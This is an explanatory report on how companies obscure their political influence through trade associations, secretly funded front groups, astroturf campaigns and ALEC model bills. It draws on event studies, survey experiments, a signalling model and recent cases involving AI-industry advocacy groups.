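In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and Werner (2016) studied whether protests make politicians less willing to associate with a company. Werner told Brooks in *Q&A* that their sample contained 203 consumer boycotts. After a boycott, politicians rejected more of the company's donations, congressional committees invited it to testify less often, and it won fewer government contracts.

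McDonnell and Werner found in *Into the Dark* that boycotted companies responded by giving less through their political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies donate to candidates, and spending more on lobbying. The companies' chief executives also gave more of their own money. Werner told Brooks that people with the same surname and address as the chief executive showed a similar pattern.

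These changes made the companies' ties to politicians harder to see. A PAC has to name every candidate it supports, while lobbying reports at the time came out only every six months and could list as little as "US Senate" and "tax", without naming the officials lobbied or stating the company's position. A chief executive's donation is public but appears under the executive's own name.

Companies' efforts to protect themselves may not fully explain the results. Politicians rejected more donations, so some of the fall in PAC giving was probably their choice. A boycotted company may also lobby more because it has more political trouble to deal with. McDonnell and Werner could not see whether these companies also paid more to trade associations, which Werner described to Brooks as a channel researchers cannot observe.

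### Reputation and traceable spending

Shanor and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds without a boycott. They followed the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 1999 to 2009, and calculated

traceable share = PAC donations / (PAC donations + lobbying spending).

The average share was 18.7%. The reputation score was a company's number of strengths minus its number of concerns, as rated by a research firm in seven areas, including the environment, employee relations and corporate governance.

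Companies with reputations one standard deviation above average had a traceable share about 25% higher than companies one standard deviation below average. When Shanor and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, a one-standard-deviation rise in reputation from the average was associated with an increase of about 14% in the traceable share. For a company with the average share, that would be a rise from 18.7% to roughly 21%, which is fairly small in absolute terms.

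Companies with few concerns had a traceable share about 40% higher than those with many, while the number of strengths made no significant difference.

The measure has a weakness. The law caps a PAC's donations to each candidate but does not cap spending on lobbying, so a company that lobbies more for any reason will have a lower traceable share. A polluter that Congress is investigating, for example, would hire more lobbyists even if it had nothing to hide.

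A second test avoids this problem because it uses only donations. Campaigns have to report the employers of their larger donors, and Shanor and colleagues checked 17,314 donations from the chief executives in their sample. About 13% of the records gave no employer or listed a different job and employer. One campaign listed Disney's Michael Eisner as a "Business Executive". Another listed Microsoft's Steve Ballmer as the head of the Business Software Alliance, the trade association now called BSA.

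Carelessness probably explains some of these entries, but it alone would not explain why they were more common for companies with poor reputations. A ten-point improvement in a company's reputation score, which ranged from −11 to 15 in the sample, was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in the share of its chief executive's donations that had an obscured employer. Because campaigns file these records, the result suggests that politicians want deniability too. Similarly, a lawmaker can meet with a trade association without being seen with its least popular member.

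Shanor and colleagues thought that companies with poor reputations might also lobby more through associations, but could not measure this. They also doubted that associations are central to most companies' political work, because companies do most of their lobbying on their own, an association's members are often rivals, and most industry associations do not concentrate on politics.

### What happened to donors whose names came out

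If secrecy protects a company, its share price should fall when the secret comes out. Researchers have tested this with leaked donor lists, usually through event studies. An event study uses the rest of the market to estimate how a company's shares would have moved that day without the news, and treats the difference between the actual and estimated movement as the effect of the news.

Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, studied an accidental disclosure from September 2014, when the New York Times published the names of 91 companies that had given to the Republican Governors' Public Policy Committee, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The 66 publicly traded companies among them gained value on average, and those in heavily regulated industries gained more. But companies whose shareholders had recently proposed that they disclose their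 political spending lost value.

A later study of another leak found the opposite reaction. In 2011, a whistleblower revealed the sponsors of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators. Texas McCombs' *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions* reports that Werner and two colleagues examined 169 listed sponsors and found that more than 59% had negative returns. Average losses ranged from 0.06% to 2.66%, depending on how many days were counted. About half of all companies do worse than expected on an ordinary day, so the 59% figure is less striking than it sounds.

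*Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) examined these two leaks and a third, which revealed in 2019 who had funded Americans for Job Security, a business league that had spent $15 million on advertisements attacking President Obama. The study measured share prices in the weeks after each leak and compared Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by its assets, in the two years before and after.

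| Exposed donors | Listed companies | Average abnormal return soon after the leak | Change in Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC, 2011 | 165 | −1.5% | +2.8% |
| Republican governors' committee, 2014 | 56 | +1.6% | +7.7% |
| Americans for Job Security, 2019 | 16 | −2.6% | −14.1% |

In a model that included all three leaks, Tobin's Q rose by 3.7% for donors to ALEC and the governors' committee and fell by 14.4% for donors to Americans for Job Security. The paper's summary gives 3.7% as the average for exposed companies, but in the model that figure excludes donors to Americans for Job Security.

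### Why the investor studies disagree

Investors seem to have judged each group by what it did. Werner told Texas McCombs that investors saw donations to the governors' committee as a sign of access to governors and their staff. ALEC was already controversial because of its positions on gun laws and voter registration, and because of allegations that it had abused its charitable status. Americans for Job Security had attacked a sitting president, which could make its donors look vindictive and give his allies a reason to dislike them.

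The studies also used different measures. The same ALEC leak appears as a loss over the first few weeks and as a gain over two years. Investors may have sold the shares at first and then changed their minds, or something unrelated may have helped ALEC's sponsors over the two years. The long-run gain is only weakly significant, so it is poor evidence that exposure helped these companies.

The fall of 14.4% calls for even more caution. It is based on 16 companies, seven of which had not given money themselves but had a director who did. The two-year period after the leak ran from late 2019, so it included the pandemic, which hurt some industries far more than others. The model allows for shocks that hit all companies equally but not for these differences between industries. In such a small sample, a few badly affected companies could account for much of the fall.

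Guedhami and colleagues also tested whether fear of retaliation motivated secret giving by examining share prices after Joe Biden, Obama's former vice president, won the 2020 election. Companies that had openly given mostly to Democrats gained value, but those that had secretly funded Americans for Job Security did not gain significantly. ALEC's Democratic-leaning sponsors also did not gain significantly, although their money had not paid for attacks on Obama, so retaliation is an uncertain explanation.

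The evidence is better for another motive, to avoid contradicting a public image. Donors to Americans for Job Security lost less if their open donations favoured Republicans, as investors would have been less surprised. Donors rarely admit to this motive, but Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said in 2022 that he had hidden his donations to Republicans because reporters would have been angry about them.

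All three leaks concern donations to political nonprofits, and such donations are a poor model for trade association dues. Americans for Job Security had the same tax status as most trade associations, but it was known for election advertising. Many trade associations publish their members' names, so a company's membership is often already public. Texas McCombs suggests lobbying through trade associations as an alternative to covert giving, because people see it as more above board. The studies show that investors sometimes care about a hidden political tie, but they don't show how investors would react to an association's letter to Congress.

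### Whether the public blames the members

A survey experiment has tested more directly whether an association protects its members from blame. In it, 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy chose between flights on two unnamed airlines. Some had first read that one of the airlines had lobbied against climate rules, and others that an airline association had done so.

People who read about the airline's own lobbying were 28 percentage points more likely to choose its competitor than people who had read nothing about lobbying. Reading about the association did not affect readers' choice of airline or make them more willing to take the train or fly less.

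People who read about the association's lobbying found both airlines less attractive. They blamed the whole industry but still wanted to fly, so neither airline lost customers to the other. This supports the idea that spreading blame works even when the lobbying is public. An airline that lobbied for climate rules won customers even when people read that the association had lobbied against those rules, which gives companies a reason to announce popular positions in their own name.

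The trips were imaginary, and people chose right after reading about the lobbying. Few real customers would have the information so fresh in their minds, so the effects are probably much smaller in practice. This protection also depends on the association including most of a company's competitors. If the competitor had not joined, customers could punish the members by switching to it.

Knight and Goldstein (2026), in *Ambiguous Actorhood*, ran a related experiment on corporate wrongdoing, though not on trade associations. They described companies with simple or complicated structures of subsidiaries, suppliers and joint ventures, and asked people whom they blamed. The more fragmented the structure, the less people blamed the main company. That blame did not shift to the other parts, so total blame fell.

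Earlier studies that Knight and Goldstein cite found that simpler arrangements protected companies less from blame. People tended to blame a company for what its suppliers did, especially when the two were closely connected. A company that chairs an association and helped write its letter may therefore have more trouble avoiding blame than one of several hundred ordinary members.

### How companies describe their associations' climate positions

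Companies sometimes have to say in writing whether they agree with their trade associations. In 2013, CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate information from companies for investors, began asking about this in its annual questionnaire. The Union of Concerned Scientists analysed the answers in *Tricks of the Trade* (2014).

More than half of the companies that received the questionnaire, including Apple, Amazon and Facebook, did not take part, and only 33% made their answers public. Of the 15 companies that reported sitting on the board of the National Association of Manufacturers, 9 said their own climate position was "mixed" or "inconsistent" compared with the association's.

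A company with a director on an association's board can truthfully say it disagrees with the association's position after losing a vote. It can also say so after keeping quiet at the board meeting, or after privately supporting the position. Companies' answers to CDP don't distinguish between these cases, so their denials are hard to disprove. CDP also asked companies to compare their positions with the associations' positions as UCS had described them, so some may have disagreed with the description.

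UCS compared companies' answers to a climate questionnaire with the public board lists of four large associations and found that most of the companies listed had not mentioned their seats. According to DeSmog's *Tricks of the Trade*, 32 companies on the US Chamber of Commerce's board answered publicly, and only UPS disclosed its seat. Some omissions may have been unintentional, since the employee who completes the questionnaire may not know who represents the company at the Chamber. But the omissions still made the companies look less responsible for the Chamber's position than they were.

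Smaller companies may have had less to hide. Many indicated that they could not influence their associations' climate positions, so larger members may have controlled those groups.

### Other reasons to let an association speak

A company may stay silent because its association's lawyers have followed a rule for years and know more about it, leaving a member that agrees with them little to add. If that were the reason, the company would probably be equally quiet about popular positions. In 2020, Volkswagen took no public position on stricter EU exhaust limits while its associations lobbied against them. A year later, it supported a phase-out of combustion engines in its own name. This fits the idea that companies use associations to keep their names off unpopular positions, but powerful car associations opposed the phase-out, so Volkswagen could hardly have relied on them to support it.

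Companies may also stay silent because they fear retaliation, even when their position is popular. Guedhami and colleagues cite Donald Trump's threat in January 2024 to bar donors to his rival Nikki Haley from his political movement. A company with government contracts may have similar fears. When ITI wrote to the Pentagon about supply-chain designations, a member that sold to the military could support the letter without putting its own name to criticism of a customer.

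Defenders of anonymous giving say it protects free speech, free association and donors' privacy. In 2021, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required nonprofits to name their major donors to state officials. Shanor and colleagues argue for more disclosure, because politicians act more in line with public opinion when voters can see who supports them. Neither argument depends on companies having bad motives. The same secrecy protects a company from officials who want revenge and from customers with a fair complaint.

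A company can also be blamed for positions that other members wanted. One that joined ALEC for its work on taxes could be held responsible for ALEC's gun bills. Werner told Texas McCombs that investors feared ALEC's bad reputation would spread to its sponsors. They reacted worse when a company's support for ALEC clashed with the politics of most of its employees, as at Amazon and General Mills, probably because they expected unrest to make it harder to keep and recruit staff. Companies with a good record on social responsibility lost less, probably because investors assumed they had a sensible business reason for giving.

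## Front groups and manufactured grassroots campaigns paid for by technology companies

A trade association's name and member list usually show that businesses pay for it. A front group presents itself as independent while a company or industry funds or directs it. Astroturf is a paid campaign made to look like spontaneous public support. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) traces the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas senator, who used it for the artificial grassroots campaigns of public relations firms.

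Front groups and astroturf campaigns often go together, but either can exist without the other. A front group may publish only reports and op-eds and claim no popular following, and a company can pay for thousands of letters to Congress without setting up a group.

### How to recognise a front group

Companies often pay for coalitions openly, as the seven members of America's AI Deployer Council do. Four questions help tell such a coalition from a front group.

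| Question | Openly funded coalition | Front group |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Backers that it names | A company or industry that it does not name |
| Who decides? | Its members or an independent board | The funder, or people the funder chose |
| What does the name suggest? | The interest that pays | Some other interest, such as parents or small towns |
| Does the audience learn who pays when the group speaks? | Yes, in the advertisement, email or letter | No, or only on a website or in a later tax filing |

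A group is a front if a company or industry controls it or supplies most of its money, and the people who receive its messages would not know that. Disclosure in the message itself matters most. A company can pay for a group and make all its decisions without deceiving anyone, as long as the company's name is on the message. The group's own name is the weakest evidence that it is a front, because most political groups choose a flattering one.

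Lyon and Maxwell give the example of People for the West!, which called itself "a grassroots campaign supporting western communities". In 1992 it got 96% of its funding from corporate sponsors, including mining companies that wanted to keep an 1872 law that let them buy public land for $5 an acre. Its chair directed state legislative affairs for Asarco, another mining company.

### Why a company pays someone else to speak

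Lyon and Maxwell built a model to explain what a company gains from funding a grassroots campaign. Officials have to decide how strictly to regulate a factory, but they don't know how much harm it does. The firm that owns it wants lenient rules however harmful it is, so officials learn nothing from the firm's lobbying. A sympathetic local group knows the harm and also prefers lenient rules, but it wants stricter ones if the harm is greater.

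Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and officials want the strictness of the rules to match it. The group wants rules 1.5 less strict than officials do, so its ideal strictness is 0.5 or 2.5. Its loss is the square of the distance between the rules and its ideal, and lobbying costs it 4. The firm's loss is the square of the strictness.

Lobbying costs the group 4. If the harm is low, lobbying is worthwhile because it reduces the strictness from 4 to 2, which cuts the group's loss from 12.25 to 2.25. If the harm is high, the same change would cut the loss only from 2.25 to 0.25, which is less than lobbying costs. The group therefore lobbies only when the harm is low, and this expense is why officials can believe the group when it lobbies.

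Suppose the harm is high and the firm secretly pays the group 2, which is just enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Officials who suspect nothing set the strictness at 2. The firm's loss falls from 16 to 4, so it saves 12 by paying 2.

Officials who know about the tactic will expect the group to lobby whether the harm is low or high, so they will learn nothing from its message and choose 3.

| True harm | Strictness without secret payments | With secret payments that officials don't suspect | With secret payments that officials expect |
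|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Even then, the firm keeps paying when the harm is high, because a strictness of 3 instead of 4 saves it 7, or 5 after the payment. But when the harm is low, it loses 5 because officials no longer believe the group's honest message. With these numbers, the firm does no better on average than if secret payments were impossible.

Officials could investigate who paid. Let q be the share of lobbying messages they check, and suppose that a check always uncovers a payment. Officials who check enough to stop the payments can believe the group again, so an undetected payment would save the firm 12. The group would charge at least its lobbying cost minus its expected gain from laxer rules. Paying is unprofitable when

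(1 − q) × 12 < 4 − 2(1 − q),

which means that officials would have to check more than five in seven messages, or about 71%.

A disclosure rule has the same effect at lower cost. If the firm has to report the payment, officials know that the harm is high and set the strictness at 4. The payment no longer influences them, so the firm stops making it, and officials can again believe the group when it lobbies. Early drafts of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 would have required companies to report spending on astroturf, but those provisions were removed in committee. Senator Carl Levin, the bill's sponsor, told a House committee that he was disappointed.

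Lyon and Maxwell do not think disclosure would solve the whole problem. A firm can also use what they call a bear hug, openly paying a group, even an opponent, before anyone knows how great the harm is. If the group agrees always to lobby, or never to, officials who know about the payment still learn nothing from whether it lobbies. The firm in the example would prefer a guaranteed strictness of 3, with a loss of 9, to an even chance of 2 or 4, with an average loss of 10. These deals are fragile, though, because both sides may want to change the terms once they know the harm.

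The model also assumes that officials learn about the payment before they decide. A tax filing that comes out a year after the vote would not help them.

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested experimentally how people's opinions change when they learn which company is behind a front group. The group's messages shifted opinion toward its position when participants did not know who the sponsor was. Exposure removed this gain and made participants think worse of the company. Outside an experiment, exposure often comes late and reaches only some of the people who saw the original message, so a company may still benefit overall.

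### Firms that sell grassroots campaigns

Companies can buy these campaigns from specialists. Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of one such firm, Davies Communications, on how it recruited people by telephone. If someone agreed to write to a politician but had no time, the firm wrote the letter. It varied the stamps and envelopes, and used "little kitty cat stationery" for older women. *Powers Behind the Throne* (Miller, 2004) described the DCI Group, a Washington lobbying and public relations company that specialised in creating "quasi-grassroots organizations".

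In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker found that the consultants who run these campaigns tend to look for people who are already likely to take part in politics. Many participants are therefore real people with sincere views, but the client pays to mobilise only those who agree with it.

A consultancy can also set up a group that then becomes its customer. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined the Digital First Project, which promotes "market-friendly policies" on technology. It has no legal existence of its own and is a project of American Resolve, a nonprofit that a vice president of the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory founded in 2022. American Resolve paid Targeted Victory $200,405 of the $266,405 it spent in 2022 and $344,038 of the $399,473 it spent in 2023.

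Nathan Leamer, who runs the Digital First Project, was a vice president at Targeted Victory and later became executive director of Build American AI. The director of the American Innovators Network had also worked at Targeted Victory. Such overlapping careers are common in Washington and do not prove that the same people control these groups.

### Four groups and their funders

The table applies the tests to four groups that technology companies or their investors back.

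| Group | Main known backers | Known amount | Did its audience learn who paid? | Front group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Edge Project | Facebook | $4 million, 2019–2020 | On its website, but not in ads and op-eds | Yes, in its ads and op-eds |
| American Innovators Network | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and start-ups | Unpublished | It names its partners, but not on every page | No, on current evidence |
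| Build American AI | Leading the Future | $500,000 by the end of 2025 | Not in some paid posts | Partly |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | $10 million pledged | Not in many recruiting emails | Yes, while recruiting |

In 2020, The Washington Post reported that Facebook was a critical backer of the American Edge Project, a new nonprofit that could run advertisements without naming all its donors. John Ashbrook, a consultant to the group, said it stood for the "bipartisan proposition" that American innovators are essential to the country's economy, security and freedoms, according to ITPro's *Facebook reportedly spearheading political-advocacy group*. The group campaigned against new antitrust laws for technology companies.

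Ashbrook or another consultant had described Facebook as one of "a diverse set of stakeholders". The Washington Post's *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation* reported that tax records later showed only one donation to the group between December 2019 and October 2020, which was $4 million from Facebook. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counted 24 member organisations that supported and repeated the group's messages, which made a campaign paid for by one company look broad.

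American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, replied that the group had shown Facebook's name prominently on its website since launch, while the Post does not print Amazon's name on its front page. But the Post discloses in its articles about Amazon that Jeff Bezos owns the newspaper, whereas American Edge left Facebook out of its ads and op-eds. Facebook's spokesman called the $4 million a "seed grant" and said the group now had many other funders. Pixel Envy's *Reporting Live From This Glass House* describes this as plausible but notes that tax records were not yet recent enough to check it. American Edge may therefore have come to depend less on Facebook after its first year.

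The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors, launched in April 2025 with backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator (Axios, *Little tech launches new policy coalition*, 2025). The network named both in its launch announcement, along with three AI and technology companies. A partner list from April 2026 contains 31 names but no contribution amounts.

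The network sent New York legislators a memo against the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Its public campaign page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, warned that early-stage start-ups might have to close and named only the network as the sponsor. After the governor signed the bill, the network's director said in the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that the group shared the law's aims and welcomed changes made for small developers, but worried about a growing patchwork of state rules.

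The network calls its members "Little Tech", although they include Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. Someone who saw only the campaign page might not realise that large investors supported it. But the network has many declared partners, and nothing public shows that one of them supplies most of the money or makes the decisions. If Andreessen Horowitz did, the network would be much more like American Edge.

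Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the connection when the nonprofit launched, so the industry's role was public from the start. The nonprofit's individual donors are harder to identify because, as NOTUS explained, such a group can run advertisements that mention candidates and, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for", has to report only its total revenue, once a year.

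The super PAC Leading the Future had given the advocacy group $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to federal records cited in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. By August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was planning to promote data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported. The known transfer equals about 1% of that sum, and later transfers from the super PAC may account for much of the rest.

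OpenAI's role is disputed. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million, and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quoted text messages in which Leamer said four entities funded his work and "OpenAI is just one of them". He added that the corporate funders "all have a say" through the two men who run the super PAC.

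Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that those two men made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company does not direct Leading the Future and that no outside political group speaks for it. Leamer's messages are good evidence of how he saw his funders, but they do not establish that the company itself paid, because he may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman.

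Build American AI claimed to have grassroots support and advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer estimated from Google and Meta data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to recruit them, or about $1 each. Some ads said that "Congress must act now", which could attract people who wanted strict regulation, but the group's website offered a template letter for asking legislators to remove "unnecessary regulations". The supporters seem to be mostly real, but their number is a better measure of how well the ads worked than of what the public wants. Neither the group nor the super PAC answered Transformer's questions about the list.

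Wired reported that agencies offered influencers $5,000 a video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans, according to *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, The Insider's Russian summary. One post from an earlier stage of the campaign had an advertising label that did not name the sponsor, Build American AI, and its author added the name later. The group also admitted that an outside vendor was behind anonymous accounts on X that critics had exposed. These campaigns meet the definition of astroturf, but Build American AI's ordinary lobbying is closer to that of an openly industry-backed group with secret donors.

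**Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition.** On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media announced that they would support a joint California ballot measure on children's use of AI. OpenAI would commit at least $10 million to the campaign, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. Three OpenAI lawyers had set up the coalition's political committee the day before the announcement, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation described by Mysterium VPN.

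In March the coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse proposals such as age checks and limits on advertising to children. Many of its emails did not make clear that OpenAI was funding it, and some leaders found out only after its public launch, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French account of the investigation. At least two members left. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading", according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. Josh Golin of FairPlay for Kids learned about OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join.

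The coalition's members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children's safety with AI. The press had already reported OpenAI's financial support in January. But the coalition still acted as a front while it was recruiting, because a charity that received an email about a parents' coalition in March had no particular reason to connect it with that news.

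EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor in its own name to support SB 1119, a different bill on children and chatbots.

### Groups that favour stricter rules

AI companies and their staff also fund groups that want more regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines funding from both sides and estimates that AI developers (including OpenAI and Anthropic) and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and secretly funded groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

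Public First Action, a rival to Leading the Future, says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which Transformer noted was worth $380 billion. This slogan is misleading in the same way as "Little Tech". But Anthropic's support is public, so calling the group a front would require evidence that it hid this support from the people who saw its messages.

OpenAI employees have donated to Guardrails, a super PAC that favours regulation. Guardrails had received about $742,000 by June 30, 2026, while Leading the Future's main committee had raised nearly $76 million, according to Inc. (2026). Guardrails is not a front for OpenAI, because it has to name its donors and the employees gave their own money.

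OpenAI has itself accused critics of having hidden backers. It subpoenaed Encode and other small groups that opposed its plan to become a for-profit company, and its lawyer said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, as The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this". The subpoenas show that OpenAI was suspicious, but proving that Encode was a front would require evidence that a competitor controlled it or paid for most of its work.

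## Model bills written by business networks

A company that wants the same law in many states can have the text written once and then look for a legislator in each state to introduce it. This text is called a model bill, and it has blanks for the state's name and the relevant parts of its constitution. The legislator becomes the official sponsor, and the bill doesn't have to mention who wrote it.

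The best-known source of these bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Conservative activists founded it in 1973 to bring companies and state legislators together. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) put its membership at about 2,000 legislators, most of them Republicans, and several hundred companies. ALEC offers legislators bills, research and expert witnesses but, unlike most business groups, does not donate to candidates.

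### From draft to law

Most of ALEC's drafts come from outside its staff. Its senior director of policy has named companies and attorneys among the main authors. Trade associations also bring drafts. When cities began to require paid sick leave, the National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC to distribute a model bill that would stop cities from doing so.

At the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a draft model bill goes first to a task force on its subject, where legislators and private members vote, and then to ALEC's board. ALEC maintains that legislators have the final say. But Hertel-Fernandez cites New York Times reporting that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most legislators on a task force wanted. Both accounts can be true, since a draft that companies block in the task force never reaches the board.

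Companies also supply most of the money. When Hertel-Fernandez wrote, they paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year and legislators paid $50, so four companies paying the maximum contributed as much as all 2,000 legislators.

The task forces help ALEC avoid being limited, as broader business groups are, to positions that all members can accept. A private prison company and an online school can each pursue a bill in its own task force without needing the other's agreement.

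The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, reported in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it drafted ALEC's model bill on AI taxes and that ALEC's public and private members voted to adopt it at their July 2025 meeting in Indianapolis. The bill would prohibit taxes that single out AI, such as a tax on the computing power developers use to train models. It would benefit every AI company, including those that have never paid ALEC.

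A legislator then has to introduce the bill in their own state. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a state legislator he would take ideas from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and present them as his own. ALEC claimed that legislators introduced 826 bills based on its proposals in 2009 and that 115, or about 14%, became law. ALEC had an incentive to report high numbers because it advertised its successes to companies as a return on their dues.

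### Which legislators use model bills

Hertel-Fernandez argued that model bills appeal most to legislators who lack the time and staff to write their own. To test this, he combined a 1995 survey of state legislators with an internal ALEC list of 231 bills that states enacted that year. The data cover every state except Kentucky, whose legislature did not meet. The median state enacted three ALEC bills.

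The table shows how many the statistical model predicts for states at opposite extremes.

| Feature of the state | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Time legislators spend on policy, relative to campaigning and helping constituents | Least: 14 bills | Most: about 2 |
| Political position of the state government | Most conservative: 8 | Most liberal: 3 |
| Legislators' strongest supporters | Business: 6 | Labour unions: 3 |

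The prediction of 14 needs some caution, because only Virginia enacted more than 12. The result is similar with a broader measure of a legislature's resources, which combines salaries, staff spending and session length. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure is associated with nearly two fewer ALEC bills.

Hertel-Fernandez also examined 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill, including about 36% of non-Republicans. On average, ALEC bills made up 15% of a legislator's bills, but the median was only 3%, so a minority relied on them heavily.

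He used committee leadership as a measure of experience and access to staff. The model predicts that ALEC bills make up about 17% of a legislator's bills if the legislator holds no leadership positions and 7% if the legislator holds three or more. This fits his argument, but the measure is indirect. Committee chairs may introduce many bills for state agencies or party leaders, which would lower ALEC's share even if the chairs liked its proposals just as much.

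He also concluded that limited resources matter most among conservatives. For the most conservative legislators, the predicted share falls from 35% with no leadership positions to 10% with at least three. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the coefficient that tests for a difference between conservatives and liberals is not statistically significant (−0.092, standard error 0.087). Some of the gap probably arises because the model works in odds. Halving the odds reduces a 35% share to about 21%, but a 4% share only to about 2%.

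These findings describe a single year three decades ago, and they don't prove that hiring more staff would make legislators use fewer model bills. The pattern across states did persist to some extent, with a correlation of 0.43 between the number of ALEC bills each state enacted in 1995 and in 2009.

### Counting copied bills

Journalists at USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much larger count in 2019, after two years of work. They used software to compare the wording of nearly 1 million bills from Congress and all 50 states with model legislation. The bill texts came from LegiScan, a legislative database, according to the research blog beSpacific. The journalists found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model texts. More than 2,100 of them became law.

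One of the reporters said this was the first time anyone had measured how much legislation special interests write. Farrell (2019) disputed that in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, because political scientists had already done similar work. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin had compared state bills from 1995 to 2013 with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group, evidently ALEC. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from these proposals and enacted 1,573 of them.

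The two totals are similar by coincidence. The journalists counted bills that nearly copied texts from many groups over eight years. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin traced one group's proposals over 19 years and also counted bills that shared a proposal's concepts but not its wording.

Text-matching software typically breaks two documents into short runs of words and looks for runs that appear in both. This works well when a legislator copies and pastes a model bill, but it can miss a bill that the legislator has reworded. It also misses copies of model text that researchers don't have, and a single model clause inside a long budget bill.

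Text matching can also overcount copying. Many laws contain the same standard clauses, such as the one that keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down part of it. Two bills may match because both were copied from a third. A copied bill also does not necessarily benefit business. The Daily Beast's *At Least 10,000 Bills Copy Language Pushed by Corporations* notes that the 2019 findings included a bill that increased penalties for human trafficking and another that made it easier for members of the military to vote.

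Even when a law is correctly matched to a model bill, the model may not have caused it. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), ALEC's guide for legislators, points out that at least 46 states have passed laws on sexual deepfakes since ALEC adopted two model bills on them in 2023. But Virginia had passed such a law in 2019, and so many states wanted to act that most would probably have done so without ALEC.

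### The right to compute

Morabito's guide offers seven model policies on AI. The first, the Right to Compute Act, would make it harder for state and local governments to restrict computing. Another would create a state AI office that can temporarily exempt companies from regulations. A third would confirm that existing discrimination laws apply to AI, as an alternative to laws that give developers new duties, like the one Colorado passed in 2024.

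Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced this text in Montana before ALEC adopted it, and the governor signed it in April 2025. In *Right to Compute Explained*, a supporters' guide, Barkley and Chinault credit the Frontier Institute, a think tank, with helping to pass it. ALEC adopted its version on August 11, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, and Morabito says Montana's law helped inspire it. Software that attributed every match to ALEC would therefore wrongly credit it with writing Montana's law.

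The two texts are public, so anyone can compare them.

| Provision | Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) | ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* |
|---|---|---|
| Test for restricting lawful computing | Necessary, and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest | Same wording |
| Examples of a compelling interest | Risk policies for critical infrastructure, fraud, deepfakes, nuisances from data centres | Same list |
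| Constitutional basis | Montana's rights to property and free expression | A blank for each state to fill in |
| AI that controls critical infrastructure | The company or body using it must write a risk management policy | No such duty |

The main clause is identical in ALEC's and Montana's versions, including a grammatical error ("government actions … which infringes"). ALEC's version has nine sections, but several of its clauses still refer to "sections 1 through 7", as Montana's do. These details are better evidence of copying than shared ideas, which two authors could have had independently.

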